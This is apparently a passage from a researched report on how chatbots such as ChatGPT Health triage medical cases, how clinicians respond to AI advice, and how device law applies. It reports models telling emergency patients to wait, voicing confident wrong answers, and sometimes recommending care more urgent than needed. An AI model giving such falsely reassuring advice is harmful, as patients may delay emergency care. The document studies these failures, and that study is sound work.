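Some of the press coverage misread these figures. The under-triage rate across these 480 responses was 9%, but Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported under-triage in more than half of all cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the chatbot told 64.8% of the lower-risk patients to seek immediate care, but it sent none of them to an emergency department and mostly recommended an ordinary appointment.

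The four emergency vignettes describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, oxygen is slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then added that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

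The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, nauseated and urinating a lot. Blood tests show *diabetic ketoacidosis*, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Even a mild case is an emergency because it can worsen quickly. When ChatGPT Health got this case wrong, it typically identified the condition but treated the patient's alertness or normal potassium as reassuring. A follow-up question would not have fixed these replies, because the case description already included the decisive facts.

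The supplement from Ramaswamy and colleagues breaks down the 33 under-triaged responses:

| | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the testers choose. One of the journal's reviewers also pointed out that the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the study tested far fewer than 960 distinct cases.

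Missing facts often made ChatGPT Health more cautious. It recommended overly urgent care in 83 responses to patients who could stay at home, and 61 of those responses were to versions without test results. One case described a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home every time. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, often because strep was still possible. The physicians' answer was "monitor at home" for both versions. If they were right, the case could be decided without the test result, and the chatbot was too cautious. But if a strep test could have changed the advice, the chatbot was responding sensibly to missing information that it had no chance to obtain.

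Other people's opinions had a smaller effect than the abstract suggests. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3% without one. The abstract attributes this increase to family and friends who played symptoms down, but some of the remarks were alarming. It also says that most shifts were toward less urgent care, which was true of 21 of the 40. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

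ChatGPT Health also displays a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. The banner is separate from the lettered answer, so complaints about the letters do little to explain this failure.

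### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The test prompt ruled out such a conversation by requiring a one-letter answer, limiting the explanation to 150 words, and including the instruction "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

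A reviewer had raised a similar problem before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the fixed format to make the answers comparable, and that they had tried no other wording. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real users give less complete and less organised information than a vignette does. According to Digital Health Insights, they made a similar point in reply to OpenAI.

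The Oxford experiment gives some support to the argument that 52% is a lower bound, since people using chatbots chose the right care less often than the models did alone. But the ketoacidosis results are evidence against it, because the model missed the emergency five times when it had blood tests and never when it had only symptoms. Real users can also answer a model's questions, which could reduce errors. The error rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

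### Does a letter change the answer?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version of the paper, from March, they gave 17 cases to five models. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time under restrictions like those in the original prompt, and 70.1% of the time when they received an ordinary patient-style message and answered in their own words. Two other language models converted the free-text answers into levels of care.

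The difference was much larger for an asthma emergency, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format.

| Model | Sent the patient to emergency care, one-letter answer | Sent the patient to emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Requiring a letter as the answer seems to have mattered more than the instruction about questions. In a smaller test on asthma and ketoacidosis, adding that instruction to a prompt that already required a letter left GPT-5.2 at 5 right out of 10 and moved Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 7. Allowing free text raised both to 10. However, a model that must answer with a letter has little room to ask a question, so this test could not show how much the freedom to ask matters.

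The March paper's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion that the format, rather than the models' ability, drove the failures. None of the five models was ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5 mini with OpenAI's own settings, so GPT-5.2's success in free text doesn't show that the product would have done equally well. Language models wrote the 17 cases under a physician's direction, and the wording may have made the emergencies easier to spot. The free-text condition also removed a set of background instructions, so the comparison changed two things at once. Each "natural" conversation consisted of one message and one reply, which left OpenAI's main complaint untested.

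### The result reverses

In October, Fraile Navarro and colleagues published a much better test. They ran the original 60 vignettes on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and varied the wording and the answer format separately. This time, the models did slightly worse with free text overall and much worse with it on the four emergency vignettes.

| Case wording | Answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
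|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with a short explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation fixes poor triage. They also changed "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

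These six models show no clear difference in safety from ChatGPT Health when compared on the same versions of the vignettes, despite the threefold gap in the first row. The researchers tested the six models only on the plainest version of each vignette, with no remarks from friends and no obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four versions, or 25%.

Those remarks can greatly change the advice some models give. In a separate run of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department in all eight versions without a remark, but in only one of the eight with one. In the original study, such remarks had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice in clear-cut cases.

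The free-text answers were also less alarming than the 50% suggests. Every answer that counted as under-triage received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the models' advice on ketoacidosis was closer to "check your glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if they are high or you can't check". The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

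A reply of that kind gives the patient the urgent advice without waiting for an answer, so marking it as a missed emergency is harsh. It still depends on the patient reading the condition, checking whether it applies and acting on the advice. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but nobody has tested whether patients would follow them safely.

Doctors also disagree about the asthma case, the source of most of the original failures. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send that patient to the emergency room, but the physician who audited the replication did not think an immediate emergency visit was the only defensible answer. That physician's choice fell within the official range for fewer than half of the contested replies. This is one doctor's opinion on a sample weighted toward hard cases, but it makes 52% a less reliable measure of the chatbot's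 errors. The original three physicians agreed closely, perhaps partly because they worked from the same collection of guidelines.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model can detect an emergency and still advise waiting. The study examined three small open models as they processed the same vignettes. A simple classifier could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from a model's internal activity while it processed the case, whichever answer format followed. The signal was weaker when the model produced its letter answer. The format therefore seems to act mainly at the answering stage. Its effect varied by model. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points and lowered that of the other two by 10 and 7.

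Ramaswamy and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to the critique. They plan to keep testing updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The January result is already dated, because OpenAI introduced a new health section in ChatGPT in July (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

### Later tests of other chatbots

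Tests of newer models have found lower rates of under-triage, though none included ChatGPT Health. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Even a rate of 8% would be serious if it held for real emergencies.

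*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes and another A–D scale. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in nearly 96% of all their answers, so a patient could learn almost nothing from their reported confidence.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time and generally recognised emergencies well. But overall accuracy means little unless the reader knows the mix of cases. Half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%, compared with 2% in the headache example.

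For comparison, the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% in studies of dedicated triage tools, and no reports of serious harm attributable to the tools. Those studies defined under-triage differently, and the tools may question patients in ways a general chatbot does not.

### Scoring the second reply

The original study had complete and incomplete versions of every case, but it could not measure how ChatGPT Health handles missing facts. The complete versions included the test results, so the model had little need to ask for anything. In the incomplete versions it had to guess, and the scoring could not show whether it could identify what was missing.

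Free-text answers reveal more. In the October replication, about 60% of them made the urgency depend on a fact the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question, though these figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. But the test ended there, so the judges had to turn an unfinished exchange into a final recommendation. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tried adding a fifth label, "deferred", for answers that depend on missing information. The label separates conditional answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show whether the model would use the missing fact properly.

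Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance and scoring the model only after it has had a chance to request more information. If the model requests a glucose reading from the diabetic patient, the script supplies 320, and the next reply should send the patient to hospital. In a second script, the patient could have no glucose meter. In a third, the patient should never write back, to test whether the first answer is safe by itself.

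## Do clinicians catch advice that rests on missing facts?

Clinicians catch some bad advice from language models, but in trials they also gave up their own correct answers after reading wrong ones. Clinician review is still the usual safeguard, and OpenAI's terms for its clinician product rely on it. Review protects the patient only if the clinician notices a problem, and a missing fact is harder to notice than a false statement.

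### Why a missing fact is hard to see

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey studied it in aviation, medicine and the military, and explained it by the way people divide their attention. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to an initial idea, which can come from a machine, a referral letter or the doctor herself. The junior doctor who read "muscle pain and anxiety" and put off the blood test for heart damage may have been subject to both.

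A false statement is easier to catch than a missing fact because it is on the screen. Most doctors would object if a model wrote that zolpidem is safe with alcohol. But "zolpidem can help people who have trouble falling asleep" is true, and looking it up would only confirm it. To protect the woman who can't sleep, the doctor has to think of a question nobody has asked, such as whether she feels hopeless. Štajduhar (2026) argues in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* that clinical experience helps doctors notice such gaps and ask about them.

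### Trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test of automation bias. In the study, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

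| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

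All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also studied only doctors with AI training. To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to assign it at random.

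Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 and conventional resources with physicians who had only conventional resources. They had an hour to work through up to six cases, according to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. GPT-4 did well on its own, but access to it didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. In a later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

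### A citation can make wrong advice more convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam questions. After recording each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

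Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking again, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. How physicians responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
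|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer and a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the citation may not have caused every switch, since a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive might have judged its sources more generously.

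This result is worrying for incomplete cases because an accurate citation can support the advice and still not apply to the patient. An insomnia guideline could fully support zolpidem for the short version of the sleepless woman's case. A doctor who checked the guideline would find no mistake and might become more confident in the wrong treatment.

### The diagnostic copilot

None of those trials withheld a patient's facts from the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a real incomplete case, because its AI tool received only what came up in the conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients that GPT-4o simulated from a pool of 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor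 saw the tool's running list of possible diagnoses, with suggested questions and examinations.

After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57.0% with the tool and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the tool lasted about 35 seconds longer. The doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably exaggerates the benefit compared with ordinary practice. The authors' listed affiliations include the tool's maker, Medsys AI.

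The tool's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion made it their first diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the tool ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (P = 0.09), which suggests automation bias but doesn't establish it.

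At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Some of the cases may have misled the doctor and the model in the same way, or the doctor may never have asked the question that would have corrected them both. Doctors who would have made the same error anyway can't catch it by reading the advice carefully.

The tool seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 8 points lower. But the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done in the same study. This makes the tool look worse on easy cases and better on hard ones, because a case counted as easy if those doctors happened to do well on it.

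### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians fill in the patient record and a model then comments on what they have written. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews everything entered so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

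This design can detect some missing facts. Penda set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but there were so many alerts that Penda relaxed the standard. The omissions were real, but clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the records from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

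| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The largest improvement was in history-taking, the part of the visit in which a clinician finds missing facts. But the raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some may have recorded more answers without asking more questions. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

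In three of the 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the study, AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

A later randomised trial tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a modest one remains possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the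 records again preferred the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

Clinicians in the trial ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved sound advice.

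Persuading clinicians to act on alerts took effort. In the earlier study, 35–40% of visits initially ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate fell to 20% after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have limited the tool's effect.

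### What doctors leave out of the prompt

Most doctors who use a general chatbot have no such system reading their notes. They type a description themselves, and two interview studies suggest how facts get left out. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 American and Dutch primary care doctors. Doctors omitted names and dates of birth to protect privacy, and one American doctor described removing all identifiers and "just asking for pure information".

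A doctor can safely leave out a patient's name and date of birth if the prompt gives the patient's age. Age alone can determine whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat has a high risk of stroke. A doctor who asks a general question instead of describing the patient may leave out age, kidney disease or other medicines. One Dutch doctor had "learned the hard way" that fuller descriptions get much better answers. Neither study compared prompts with patients' records, so the studies don't show how often doctors omit a fact that matters.

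Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Nine used a model to check a view they had already formed. Twelve compared its answers with guidelines or other standard sources, and nine relied on their own knowledge to spot mistakes. These checks are good at exposing invented facts, which most of the trainees had encountered, but are less useful when the answer is medically correct and the description of the case was incomplete.

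A model's agreement can also mislead doctors. One trainee described "a false sense of security" when the model came up with the same idea. If a doctor overlooks a fact and then leaves it out of the prompt, the model's agreement is not an independent second opinion.

### Who should go first?

Suppose the junior doctor with the chest pain patient has not ordered the blood test for heart damage. If the model answers first, she reads "muscle pain and anxiety" before she has formed a view, and may anchor on it. If she has to record her own diagnosis first, she can compare it with the model's, but if she also wrote "muscle pain", the agreement will reassure her. If the model is limited to questions about what she has not checked, its reply could be "Have you tested for heart damage?" This would direct her to the missing test without giving her a diagnosis to anchor on.

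Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the first two designs in a randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The AI alone also did well, and clinicians working with it did not automatically do better than it did alone.

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing AI advice can still be misled by it, as happened with the 23 spoiled answers in the CORA study. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share met a key threshold, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure made such mistakes more severe but not more common.

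None of these trials tested a model that only asks questions. AI Consult's alerts about missing vital signs come close, but the tool also comments on diagnosis and treatment, and the Spanish copilot combined its questions with suggested diagnoses. Neither study measured the effect of the questions alone. A model that only asks questions is promising because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, but it would have to identify which missing facts matter. Penda's experience with history alerts suggests that clinicians would soon tire of a model that asked about everything.

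Whatever the design, review protects a patient best when the reviewer can still obtain the missing fact. A doctor seeing the patient in person can ask for it, if she has the time and thinks of the right question. Review protects the patient much less when the doctor sees only what the model saw. One Dutch doctor interviewed by Super and colleagues answered a patient's online request by giving it to an AI tool, putting the reply into friendlier language and sending it. A doctor working this way can correct a false statement, but to find a missing fact she would have to write back and ask the patient. A health service that relies on clinician review would need evidence that its reviewers ask such questions.

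## What do current rules require of systems that give medical advice?

When a general chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, nobody may well have had a legal duty to check for that danger first. Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom applies to software with a medical purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that the chatbot has none. Even when software counts as a medical device, the main rules don't expressly require it to notice missing facts, ask for them or state its assumptions.

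Suppose a student with a severe headache asks a general chatbot what to do, but doesn't mention that the pain reached full force within a minute. The chatbot, which is labelled as not for diagnosis or treatment, tells her to wait two days. If another company licensed the same model and sold it as a headache adviser, that product would be a medical device, even if it gave the same reply. The general chatbot probably would not be.

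### Intended purpose

The two products differ in their *intended purpose* (American law calls it intended use), which is what the maker wants people to use the product for. In Great Britain, a medical device is an article intended for use on human beings for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, according to *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices.

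The regulator applied this test to language models in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (MHRA, 2023). A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model that a company adapts or promotes for medical use is probably one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and the way a company sells it, as well as from its label. EU law counts promotional material as well as the label and instructions. This could matter for OpenAI, which says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment but has publicised its models' progress at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

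Intended purpose works less well as a test for language models than for a thermometer, which does only what its maker built it to do. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output. For example, a chatbot will triage a student's headache when asked, even if its developer does not want it to.

### The United States

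American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA (2026) explained the exclusion in guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
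3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third criterion and, according to the guidance, meets the definition of a device. Patients therefore have more protection than clinicians on paper, but much of it is lost in practice because the guidance refers to older policies under which the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some devices. The 2022 version of one of these policies, on mobile medical apps, covers symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility.

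The FDA has also shown little interest in regulating general chatbots. In January, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the agency did not plan to regulate platforms that simply provide information, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *FDA*. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots remained outside the agency's purview. The general chatbot's maker therefore probably had no duty under device law to assess the risk of telling the student to wait.

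The FDA's 2022 guidance treated clinicians' software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. Such software still fails the third criterion for non-device software. The main change in 2026 is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

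A missing fact can determine whether only one option is appropriate. A sleeping pill might look like the only sensible choice in the short version of the sleepless woman's case, but not in the long one. One of the FDA's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", a term the guidance doesn't define with a number. A 2% chance of a brain bleed could easily count as highly improbable, yet the bleed was the condition that mattered most in the headache example.

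The FDA treats software for urgent decisions more strictly. It does not consider such software to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the revised guidance keeps this limit. Software that helps a doctor choose a care pathway for back pain can benefit from the new policy if the pain is long-standing, but not if it follows an accident. By the same reasoning, a tool that advises a doctor whether a sudden headache can wait would probably remain a regulated device.

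### What the FDA might test in future

In August, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. It would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information.

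The paper also lists ten abilities that developers might have to test. One is gathering information, which includes asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early. Another is recognising emergencies, where both false reassurance and needless alarm would be counted as errors. Developers would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and some might have to use trained actors or real patients. Those tests could reveal problems that simulated patients miss, as happened in the Oxford experiment.

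These ideas may take years to become policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. The FDA's new paper also leaves open which functions count as devices, so its tests might never apply to the student's chatbot.

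The FDA has little experience with medical devices that use generative AI. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, reports one clearance in December 2025, for a product from UpDoc. The two sources may define such devices differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, a design in which the language model talks to the patient but doesn't decide the treatment.

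### The European Union

Two EU laws can apply to the same product. One, the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. If people use the software's output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it belongs in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upward, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

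The AI Act adds its own duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. A combined assessment is meant to cover both the AI Act and medical device law.

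Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for emergency patient triage, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not going to be ready in time. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

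If the headache adviser were on sale in the EU, its maker would have to assess the risk that a patient doesn't mention that the headache started suddenly, and a notified body would have to review the maker's evidence. Neither requirement is likely to apply to the general chatbot, because the AI Act's high-risk categories also depend on intended purpose. The Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can include effects on public health. A developer might therefore have to consider medical advice in general, but that duty doesn't specifically require it to test what the chatbot tells people with headaches.

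### The United Kingdom

Under the MHRA's 2023 test, the general chatbot is unlikely to be a device in Britain either. The headache adviser would be a device, and its maker would have to state its intended purpose. This statement should describe the product's structure and function, the patients, the users and the setting, according to the NHS guide *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*. The MHRA interprets these statements as broadly as possible, so a vague one could bring more uses within the rules than the maker wanted.

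England's health service has two further standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the software. Both require a log of possible hazards, a written safety case and a suitably qualified clinician to oversee safety.

If a family doctor's practice put the general chatbot on its website to advise patients, the manufacturer and the practice would each have to consider what happens when a patient leaves out a red flag. When the student opens the same chatbot on her own phone, no health organisation has deployed it, so neither standard applies.

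### What a disclaimer changes

A label such as "not for diagnosis" is evidence of the maker's purpose, so it can help keep a product outside device law, but it is much less useful as a safety measure. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* reports the MHRA's view that such disclaimers are inadequate when better design or other protection could reduce the risk. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. The guidance covers tools that take notes during consultations, but the reasoning applies just as well to advice. For example, a developer that knows people ask its chatbot about headaches could program it to ask whether the pain started suddenly.

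Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, adding "talk to your doctor" would also not make an instruction less directive. "Wait two days, but talk to your doctor if you're worried" is still an instruction for the student to wait.

Both positions concern products that are already medical devices. A disclaimer may help keep a general chatbot outside the medical device rules, even though it would be inadequate if those rules applied.

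### Does any rule cover missing facts?

The FDA's fourth criterion comes closest to addressing incomplete cases. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that software meet this criterion by identifying the information it needs and showing the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing input. In one example, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. But this is a recommendation, and developers may meet the criterion in another way.

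| Document | Applies to | Provision on missing facts | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Clinicians' software that its maker wants to keep outside device law | Output should show missing input | No |
| FDA discussion paper | Possible future medical devices | Tests could include follow-up questions | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | None expressly; makers must reduce foreseeable risks, by design where possible | Yes |
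| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Medical devices that need a notified body, and some other systems | None expressly; makers must manage risks | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Health software in England's NHS | None expressly; makers and users must control hazards | Yes |

The general duties to manage risk could still require a follow-up question. If the headache adviser's maker finds that patients often don't mention that a headache came on suddenly, but do when asked, leaving out the question would be hard to justify. A regulator can enforce this without a special rule on missing facts, but only if it has authority over the product.

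The FDA's recommendation would also be hard to apply to a general chatbot. The kidney program has a list of expected inputs and can check which are missing. A chatbot accepts whatever the student types, and the facts it needs depend on her symptoms and her question. A useful rule would probably have to require testing whether the chatbot asks for decisive facts in a range of cases, roughly as the discussion paper suggests.

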